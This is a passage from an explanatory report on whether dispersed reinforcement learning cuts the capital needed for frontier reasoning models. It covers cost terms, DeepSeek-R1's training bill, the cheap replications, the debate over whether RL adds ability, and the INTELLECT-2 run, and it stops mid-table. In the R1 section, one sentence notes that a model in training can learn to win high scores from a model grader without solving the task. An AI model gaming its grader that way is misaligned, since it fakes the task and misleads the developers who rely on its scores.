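# Whether dispersed reinforcement learning lowers the capital barrier to frontier-level reasoning models

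## What a reasoning model costs to train and which costs can be spread out

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing software bugs, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

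Pre-training favours rich companies because it ties up thousands of processors in closely wired data centres for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to divide up. Most of its computing goes into generating attempts at problems, which rented machines in many places can do, starting from an open-weight model that anyone can download. In dispersed RL, these machines are distant from the ones that update the model's weights. If it works well enough, a start-up, a university group or an online community might match Anthropic, OpenAI or Google without first raising the money for a data centre. The price of a data centre is a large part of the capital barrier, the money a developer must own, borrow or commit before it can train a competitive model. Two common beliefs about AI depend on a high barrier: that concentrated computing power secures a lasting lead, and that governments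 have only a few developers to oversee.

### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats one cycle many times. As *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the cycle starts with a batch of prompts, each stating a task. The current model, which in the first cycle is the base model, generates a group of rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, written token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. A grader then scores each rollout. In maths it checks the final answer, in programming it runs tests on the code, and for vaguer tasks a second language model marks the attempt against a rubric.

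The scored rollouts go to the learner, a closely linked cluster of GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI training). Under GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the learner compares the rollouts within each group. The standard form subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 2 rollouts out of 64 solve a problem and score 1, while the other 62 score 0. Each success then gets a value of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18, and the learner changes the weights to make the successful attempts likelier. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every value is zero and the computing used on those rollouts is wasted. Several of the 18 industry people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. After each update, the learner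 sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

A machine generating rollouts needs the current weights, a prompt and whatever software the task involves. It doesn't need the other machines' outputs, and if it drops out, the others can carry on. The learner's GPUs, however, work together on each update, so they have to exchange partial results before it is complete. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) show in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that if this exchange runs over the public internet, with 4 seconds of computing and 60 seconds of synchronising per batch, the GPUs do useful work 6.25% of the time. In pre-training, every forward pass (the model makes a prediction) is followed by a backward pass (the computer works out the correction). RL needs far fewer corrections per prediction, with as many as 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, according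 to Kryś and colleagues.

Rollouts also make up most of the work. Wu and colleagues found that they took up to 73% of the time when the same GPUs alternated between generating rollouts and training, and they cite another measurement of up to 90%.

Sending the new weights back to the rollout machines is the difficult part. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo et al., 2026) gives transfer times for a small model of 8 billion weights, which fills about 16 gigabytes. The transfer took 1.3 seconds inside a data centre and 128 seconds over a link of one gigabit per second, nearly three times the 45 seconds the machines needed to generate their rollouts. One remedy is to send only the weights that have changed. About 1% of that model's weights differed after a step, partly because RL makes tiny adjustments and the rollout machines store numbers too coarsely to register many of them. Sending only the differences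 cut the traffic 79-fold without losing any information the machines could have used.

The other remedy is to let the machines keep working with old weights while the new ones travel. This makes rollouts stale, with staleness measured as the number of weight updates the model was behind when it produced a rollout. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a maximum staleness and discards any rollout that exceeds it. Moderate staleness did little harm there, but too much made training diverge. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a few long rollouts can also hold up a whole batch if the learner waits for them all. Many systems already accept one step of staleness to avoid this wait, even inside a single data centre.

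Dispersed RL can be distributed or decentralised, and Kryś and colleagues complain that people confuse the two in policy debates. A distributed run uses several sites under one coordinator, which is how a large company would do it. A decentralised run uses computers contributed by many owners, who may not know or trust one another. The distinction matters a good deal for oversight because a distributed run still has somebody in charge.

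### The bill, term by term

The cost of developing a reasoning model splits into five terms:

*Total* = *B* + *R* + *L* + *E* + *X*

*B* is the cost of the base model, *R* the cost of the rollouts and *L* the cost of the learner. *E* is the cost of the task environments, which consist of the tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the graders. *X* is everything spent on experiments, including failed ones. These terms exclude salaries. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of four large models from 2020 to 2023.

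Using free base weights, renting hardware instead of owning it, and dispersing the training work each reduce a different part of the cost, though accounts of cheap reasoning models tend to conflate them.

| Term | Free base weights | Renting instead of owning | Scattering the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (*B*) | Remove it for whoever downloads | Turns capital into running cost for whoever pre-trains | Little effect on the cases here |
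| Rollouts (*R*) | No direct saving | Turns capital into running cost | Can make them cheaper |
| Learner (*L*) | No direct saving | Turns capital into running cost | Little; its GPUs stay together |
| Environments (*E*) | No direct saving | Affects only the machines that run them | Little; most of the price is for building them |
| Experiments (*X*) | Spare the downloader those behind the base model | Turns capital into running cost | Can make the rollouts in them cheaper |

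Free weights give the largest saving because they reduce *B* to zero for whoever downloads them. Another company still paid for the pre-training, and the saving lasts only as long as such companies keep releasing good models.

Renting hardware changes when the money is due and who takes the risk. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy. The final training run, which produced the released model, cost $40 million in electricity and depreciation (the share of the hardware's value that the run used up). Someone who rents also pays the owner a margin, and estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those based on depreciation. On that rough basis, a renter would have paid $80 million for the same run, which is twice what it cost the owner but a tenth of the hardware's purchase price.

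Scattering saves less, and it is easy to credit it with savings that come from a better lease. Ruan and colleagues list prices for sixteen H100s, Nvidia's standard training chip of 2023. Two fast-linked machines cost $38 an hour from one provider with a minimum of a week, or $32 from another with a minimum of a day. Two machines at different providers, joined by an ordinary link, cost $27 with a minimum of an hour. Take an experiment that lasts 48 hours. The weekly lease comes to about $6,400, the daily lease to about $1,540 and the scattered pair to about $1,300. Nearly all of the fall from $6,400 comes from not paying for five idle days, and scattering accounts for the last $240. (It will also take somewhat longer over the slower link.)

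The rollout cost is the number of tasks times the rollouts per task, the tokens per rollout, and the price per token. In Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, one task uses 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which costs $480 in a single run and $2,400 over five uses across research and production. Mechanize sells RL environments and argues that customers should buy expensive ones, so a high token price helps its case. At $1.50 per million tokens, a single run of the same task would cost $48.

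Tasks can cost as much as the rollouts. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite about $20,000 for a working imitation of a website, and one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complicated as Slack. At those per-task prices, a developer would pay $2 million to $20 million for 10,000 tasks and, on Mechanize's assumptions, $4.8 million for the rollouts in one training run on them. Cheap GPUs reduce only the rollout cost. Maths problems with known answers are much cheaper than other tasks because they need hardly any environment.

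The cost of experiments is harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. That range now looks low for whole companies. Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A follower may be able to skip some experiments, because papers, rumours and the leader's outputs reveal what works, but Denain and Wu had too few companies to tell how much this saves.

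Suppose rollouts account for 73% of the combined cost of rollouts and the learner, and scattering makes them 30% cheaper. The combined cost then falls by 22%. If environments and experiments cost as much as rollouts and the learner together, the total cost falls by 11%. These inputs are illustrative, and measurements on real systems vary, but under no plausible inputs would cheaper rollouts alone remove the whole capital barrier.

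### Three meanings of "reproducing frontier reasoning"

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer's models have reached at a given date, so whether small developers can reproduce frontier reasoning depends on which date's frontier they have to match.

Last year's frontier is the easiest target, and there is good evidence that developers outside the leading laboratories reach it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index of general capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. All these estimates are under a year, but they describe the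 best open-weight models regardless of who made them or what they cost. A university group that downloads one has last year's frontier before it has done any RL, so reaching that level is weak evidence that dispersed RL works.

A developer may instead want to match today's frontier in one domain. RL can then supply the needed improvement, because the developer trains only on its own tasks. Ramp, a financial software company, trained a model of 35 billion weights that beat Anthropic's Opus, a much more general model, at finding answers in spreadsheets. It was also faster and far cheaper than Haiku, Anthropic's small model. This account comes from the firm that sold Ramp the training tools, but the result is unsurprising because a narrow task with a checkable answer is the best case for RL.

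A leader would lose its advantage if rivals matched today's frontier across the board. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. That is close to general parity on those tests, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October that the best open-weight model was still 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities. The gap may also reopen. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and close in. Moonshot also trains its own base models, so its success is little evidence of what a small firm can do by applying RL to somebody else's.

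### Wider access or a higher frontier

Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, a funding announcement of July 2026, states the optimistic case clearly. Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that rents out computing and sells tools for RL. "Pre-training concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs," the company writes. "RL breaks that open". It argues that a company can now train a model directly on its own product and keep improving it in use, and that the only thing missing was infrastructure, which used to exist only inside the leading laboratories. Prime Intellect supplies that infrastructure, so it has an obvious interest in the claim. Its investors evidently found the claim credible, since Axios (2026) gave the company's valuation as $1 billion. However, the announcement's main example is Ramp, which matched the frontier in one domain. Thousands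 of firms could own good specialised models while four or five laboratories still make all the best general ones.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the main reason to expect that outcome. In their model, hardware prices determine how much computing a developer gets for its money, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance it gets from that computing. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, yields more performance. By the time a small developer can afford to match the old frontier, the best-funded developer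 has moved past it and therefore reaches each new capability first.

Dispersed RL may make rollouts cheaper for large developers as well as small ones. Kryś and colleagues expect this of decentralised training, since the largest companies can quickly adopt any innovation that helps them. Ruan and colleagues measured 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar from scattered GPUs as from reserved clusters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Even with the largest gain Ruan and colleagues measured, a developer with a tenth of the budget of a rival using reserved clusters would generate less than a sixth as many tokens.

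Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from an efficiency gain, then relax the assumption mostly in the leaders' favour, because leaders keep their algorithms secret and design their own chips. Dispersed reinforcement learning may instead favour smaller developers. A laboratory that already has huge, fast clusters gains little from being able to use small, scattered groups of GPUs on slow links, whereas a university that cannot reserve a large cluster gains a lot. Pilz and colleagues also name released weights as a way around the investment barrier, and they allow that a leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling or returns diminish quickly.

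The main dispute is over how quickly returns diminish. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare a developer with a fixed budget to one whose investment in computing grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a small power of the computing used, so each further improvement takes far more computing than the last. With their figures, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, although the gap in spending keeps growing.

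Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this carries over to RL. Their result assumes that every model learns from the same fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts and might go well beyond what people have written down, in which case a better-funded developer's model may learn entirely different things.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, narrows the disagreement. It proves that on any measure with an upper limit, the fixed budget eventually catches up, provided that more computing never lowers the score. On a measure without a limit, it generally catches up only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, which is extremely slow. The paper's example is two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every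 few hours and wants each piece to be right. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. That length of time has no obvious limit, and the larger budget keeps its lead.

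## DeepSeek-R1 and the low-cost replications of 2025

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Within weeks, small groups announced that they had reproduced some of its results for $4,500, or even for $30. The prices are real, but they bought much smaller models than R1, and every project started from weights that somebody else had paid to produce, so they do not show that the capital barrier had almost gone.

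### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek described its method in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. The base model was DeepSeek's V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

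DeepSeek first ran RL on V3-Base without giving it any worked solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, 512 in total. A simple program scored the answers and added reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using a language model as the grader for these tasks because a model in training can learn to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

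R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates. The model's answers also grew much longer. It began to recheck its steps and try alternatives, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL again. It then used the resulting model to write worked solutions and removed the wrong ones, which left about 600,000. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, trained V3-Base on the whole set, and finished with 1,700 more RL updates.

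| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

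V3 in this table is DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base as R1. R1's large gains over V3 are in maths and contest programming, where a program can check an answer in moments. Software repair improved much less, which DeepSeek attributes to having done little RL on such tasks because each attempt took too long to evaluate. This weakness is a result of the environment cost described in the previous section.

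Memorised answers do not fully explain R1's gains in maths. On AIME 2025, a contest held after R1 was trained, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3.

By the end of 2025, the leading models answered nearly every AIME question correctly, so a score of 43% or 80% on the 2024 contest is now useful only for measuring how much a training method improved a given model. The measure is coarse, because the 2024 contest had 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

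### What R1 cost

DeepSeek first disclosed the training cost, $294,000, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. The training ran on 512 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower networking. R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The later RL for R1 took about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and generating the training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 for each of the 147,000 GPU-hours.

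Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* had estimated the cost at about $1 million. It multiplied updates (8,000) by questions per update (1,024), answers per question (64) and average answer length (4,000 tokens) to get about 2 trillion generated tokens. At 8 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per active weight per token, that comes to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the 3 × 10²⁴ used in pre-training.

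DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size, so Epoch AI took one from an earlier DeepSeek paper and named it as the biggest uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per update, but DeepSeek used 512. With the published settings, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in all. At 4,000 tokens each, that is about 21 billion tokens, a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length allowed, the total would be only about 200 billion.

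The dollar estimate was much closer, at a little over three times the disclosed figure, because a second error partly offset the first. Epoch AI assumed that RL used the GPUs about as efficiently as pre-training did. If R1-Zero's training used 21 billion tokens, each GPU-hour did roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a GPU-hour of V3's pre-training. The gap would be narrower if the average answer was longer than 4,000 tokens, as it may well have been. GPUs in RL spend a lot of time waiting, and renters pay for that time too, so GPU-hours are a better guide to the cost of RL than FLOP.

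Both figures cover only the rollouts and the learner for R1 itself. The largest cost they omit is the base model. Epoch AI put V3's pre-training at 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rental rate, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives about $6 million. All the training that turned V3-Base into R1 used 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. Epoch AI judged that most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap and fast base model.

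Neither figure includes staff or experiments. DeepSeek mentions testing its method on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips, but its total excludes that work and the people who checked training examples.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. These costs should not all be attributed to R1, which used 512 GPUs for less than twelve days. But V3's pre-training had used 2,048 GPUs for 55 days, and a company needs substantial spare capacity to try many ideas before choosing one.

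The $294,000 figure is a realistic estimate of an outsider's cost only if V3-Base stays free to download and the recipe works the first time. In that case, the free weights save the outsider $5.3 million, about 18 times the remaining cost. The outsider could cover the rest by renting 512 GPUs instead of buying them. Dispersed training contributed nothing to these savings, because DeepSeek ran everything on one cluster.

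### The replications

The Berkeley project TinyZero had the most striking price, a reported $30. Its leader, the doctoral student Jiayi Pan, wrote that his team had reproduced R1-Zero in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The project replicated one phenomenon, that RL alone could teach a model to search for and check solutions to one puzzle. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described this as a replication of R1, although the result could not have been used in place of R1.

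DeepScaleR, by Luo, Tan and colleagues, used RL on about 40,000 competition problems to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%, slightly above the 40.0% scored by o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1. The run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost $4,500. It saved compute partly by starting with a short limit on answer length and raising it in stages, to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues calculated that copying DeepSeek's settings would have taken at least 70,000 GPU-hours even for a model this small, which is about $83,000 at the same hourly price.

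DeepScaleR also began with a model that had learned from R1. DeepSeek had trained several small open-weight models on its 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and released the trained models along with R1. This technique, called distillation, teaches a student model to imitate a stronger teacher's written answers. The starting score of 28.8% was therefore a product of DeepSeek's RL, and the $4,500 paid for the 14.3 points gained after that.

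*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent replication. The team, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, ran RL directly on base models of 7 and 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with no distillation beforehand. They used 129,000 problems and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their larger model beat the 47.0% that DeepSeek's own RL run on the same 32-billion-weight base had scored on AIME 2024.

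Measured in rollouts, Hu and colleagues' training was no more efficient than DeepSeek's, although they stress that it needed only a tenth of the steps. Each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts, compared with DeepSeek's 512, so their 1,200 steps add up to 9.8 million rollouts, while 12,000 of DeepSeek's steps would need 6.1 million. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, estimated the cost from the published training scripts at about $103,000 for the larger model and $6,300 for the smaller one. The more faithful replications cost closer to what DeepSeek spent, and this one still had less than a twentieth of R1's weights.

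Some of the cheapest projects used no RL. *s1* (2025), from Stanford and the University of Washington, selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, reports that the training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, about seven GPU-hours, and cost a few tens of dollars. *s1* also improved the model's accuracy by making it reason for longer, blocking the token that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait".

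| Project | Starting model | Method | Cost of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | A small language model | RL on one number game | Under $30 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion weights, already distilled from R1 | RL on maths | $4,500 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | RL on maths and reasoning | About $103,000 (estimate) |
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Distillation from Gemini | A few tens of dollars |

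DeepSeek compared RL and distillation on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. RL brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6% and 57.2%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares the compute each method needs at this size. Distillation took 920 examples and a few hours on 16 GPUs, while RL typically takes more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU-hours.

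A small developer in 2025 who wanted a good small reasoning model was therefore better off distilling a stronger model than running RL. This saving is separate from the three in the previous section. Like free base weights, distillation lets a developer avoid a cost that another developer has already paid. It requires a better model to copy, so it can bring a developer close to last year's frontier but is unavailable to the developer who sets the frontier.

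The replications did establish that the method was sound. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure it hadn't, but that other labs' replications suggested the method was good enough without those outputs.

### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

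The low-cost runs may have been cheap because the base model could already do most of the reasoning, and RL merely made it do so reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. RL-trained models scored higher than their base models with a single attempt, but lower when *k* was large.

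An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 1.25% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves the first almost certainly and the second 72% of the time, for an average of 86%, while the RL-trained model averages 50%. RL has made the model far more useful but slightly narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues often saw such narrowing as training went on. They also found that distillation, unlike RL, could give a model new ways of reasoning.

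A model can pass this test by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning, and found that the base models already had some tendency to produce the RL-trained models' solution paths.

DeepSeek's own account fits this reading fairly well. Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it. V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code in pre-training, and its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

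Experiments with deliberately poor training signals suggest the same thing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen maths model at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little or nothing. Akgül and colleagues cite another experiment in which training on a single problem produced large improvements.

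The gains from an RL recipe can depend heavily on the base model, which should lower confidence in any replication that used only Qwen models. Akgül and colleagues collected costs and scores that include those of SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied one recipe to many base models. Each run on a 7-billion-weight model cost about $600. On six maths tests, the recipe raised the average score of a Qwen model specialised in maths from 22.9% to 46.1%, and that of the general Qwen model from 35.1% to 41.0%. A model from the French company Mistral went from 5.6% to 5.5%.

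Akgül and colleagues go further and argue that RL may be unnecessary. They compared four RL-trained models with their base models, token by token. The top-ranked next token differed at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain, and the RL-trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five. When they replaced only those tokens in the base model's output, its score matched the RL-trained model's exactly. They then trained small add-ons to the base models, using about 1,000 rollouts on 50 problems and adjusting mainly the uncertain positions. The add-ons cost $4 to $25 each and often equalled or beat the RL-trained models.

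One reason for caution is that changing a few tokens can greatly change a model's ability. In an answer of 5,000 tokens, changing 2% of them changes 100 decisions. If the base model had a 30% chance of making each of those decisions correctly, and all of them mattered, it would get the whole sequence right about once in 10⁵² attempts. Real solutions leave more room for error, but a model can rank the right token among its top five at every step and still almost never find the solution.

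The scores also give reason to doubt the comparison. Akgül and colleagues report a score of 7.5% for DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, below the model it was trained from, whereas Luo and colleagues reported 43.1%. They report 6.7% for the larger Open-Reasoner-Zero, whereas Hu and colleagues reported more than 47.0%. Differences that large probably come from the testing conditions, such as a tighter limit on answer length. If so, the tests kept the models from using the long reasoning they had learned through RL, and the $25 method matched models that were performing below their trained ability.

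Researchers who disagree reply that most RL runs are too short to show new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained the same distilled 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepScaleR used, but for more than 2,000 updates and on a wider mix of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model did worst. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues, arguing that RL can go beyond the base model if the training tasks come in a suitable order. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has since run a repeated-sampling test on its own model, Composer 2.

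Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, take a position between these two. In controlled experiments, they found that RL produced genuine gains only on problems at the edge of the model's competence, which were difficult but not out of reach. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence as a whole. It explains why short runs on familiar maths mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and how a curriculum could help, since mastering one set of problems brings slightly harder ones within reach.

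### How much a cheap run can buy

If RL only brings out ability the base model already has, a cheap run can achieve most of the possible improvement, and a leading laboratory gains little by spending a hundred times as much on RL with the same base model. But small developers' models could then never be much better than the best base model that someone else releases, and the capital barrier would be almost entirely in pre-training.

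Dispersed RL would hardly matter in that case. The 22% saving from the previous section's illustration, applied to all of R1's $294,000, would be about $64,000, while the base model cost $5.3 million. The same percentage would save less than $1,000 on DeepScaleR.

If RL can add new ability, developers can keep spending more on rollouts for as long as the results improve. Dispersing the rollouts would then save a lot of money, but the developers with the most money could also buy the most new ability. Dispersed RL is therefore most useful when a large budget is hardest to match.

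On the intermediate view, the cost of reinforcement learning depends on how far a problem is beyond the base model's ability. A group of rollouts with no successes is wasted. With DeepSeek's 16 rollouts per question, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time succeeds at least once in 28% of groups. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, and each success takes twenty times as many rollouts. If the model never solves the problem, no number of rollouts is enough, and the developer needs either easier problems leading up to it or a better base model.

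## INTELLECT-2 and reinforcement learning on contributed GPUs

DeepSeek trained R1 on one cluster that it controlled. In April 2025 Prime Intellect, which sells RL tools, started a run in which anyone with suitable GPUs could generate the rollouts. On 11 May it released the resulting 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, along with the code and data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that more than 800 machines took part and that, as of December, the run was still the largest decentralised RL run. The engineering worked, but INTELLECT-2 scored about the same as the free model it was trained from.

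### Who supplied the computing

Prime Intellect ran the learner on a cluster it trusted, and contributors' machines generated the rollouts. The launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, set the minimum hardware for contributors at four RTX 3090s, a gaming card from 2020. Together the four cards have 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model's 62 gigabytes of weights. The learner needs far more, because it also stores the corrections to every weight. Prime Intellect planned to give slower machines the problems with shorter length limits, so that all the machines would finish at about the same time.

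The contributed GPUs did most of the computation. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating rollouts used 4 to 4.5 times as many FLOP as the learner, or about 80% of the total. The contributors' share of GPU-hours was probably higher still, because GPUs generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The ratio also depends on how Prime Intellect filtered rollouts. Each batch had 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, and the learner used only groups of 16 that contained both successes and failures. Contributors kept generating rollouts until they had filled the batch with such groups, and the discarded rollouts count towards the 80%. This approach suits a network with plenty of free GPUs better than a developer who pays for every rollout.

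Prime Intellect sent each new set of weights through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average, while the contributors and the learner kept working. Each contributor's machine attached a fingerprint of its calculations to its rollouts, which slowed it by about 1%. Trusted validators rechecked a sample, usually within a minute, to catch anyone who used a smaller or altered model. The main extra cost was therefore the relay servers and validators, which Prime Intellect had to provide itself.

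It is harder to establish what anyone paid, because Jaghouar and colleagues do not report a dollar cost, the size of the learner's cluster or any payments to contributors. A ledger recorded each contributor's work, and machines that submitted bad work were expelled and "slashed", a cryptocurrency term for losing a deposit, but the ledger and penalties ran on a test network.

The report acknowledges 18 contributors by name or online handle, and at least one handle appears to be an author's. Eighteen contributors with 800 machines would average more than 40 each. Unless the list is far from complete, most of the computing came from people or firms with a lot of hardware rather than from thousands of gamers each lending a graphics card. Some of it came from full H100 servers.

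The run's size gives a rough idea of what the contributions were worth. Jaghouar and colleagues ran all their experiments over two weeks, and the learner needed about 22 minutes per batch, so it could have processed at most about 920 batches, or 3.8 million rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. At DeepSeek's rate of GPU-hours per rollout, the run would have taken about 71,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $142,000 at $2 an hour. Counting the discarded rollouts would raise that figure and shorter answers would lower it, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But Kryś and colleagues put Prime Intellect's funding at $20 million in 2025, so it could have rented the GPUs.

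### The scores

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba that had already been through extensive RL. Jaghouar and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, QwQ-32B and R1 with the same software.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 | 78.6 |
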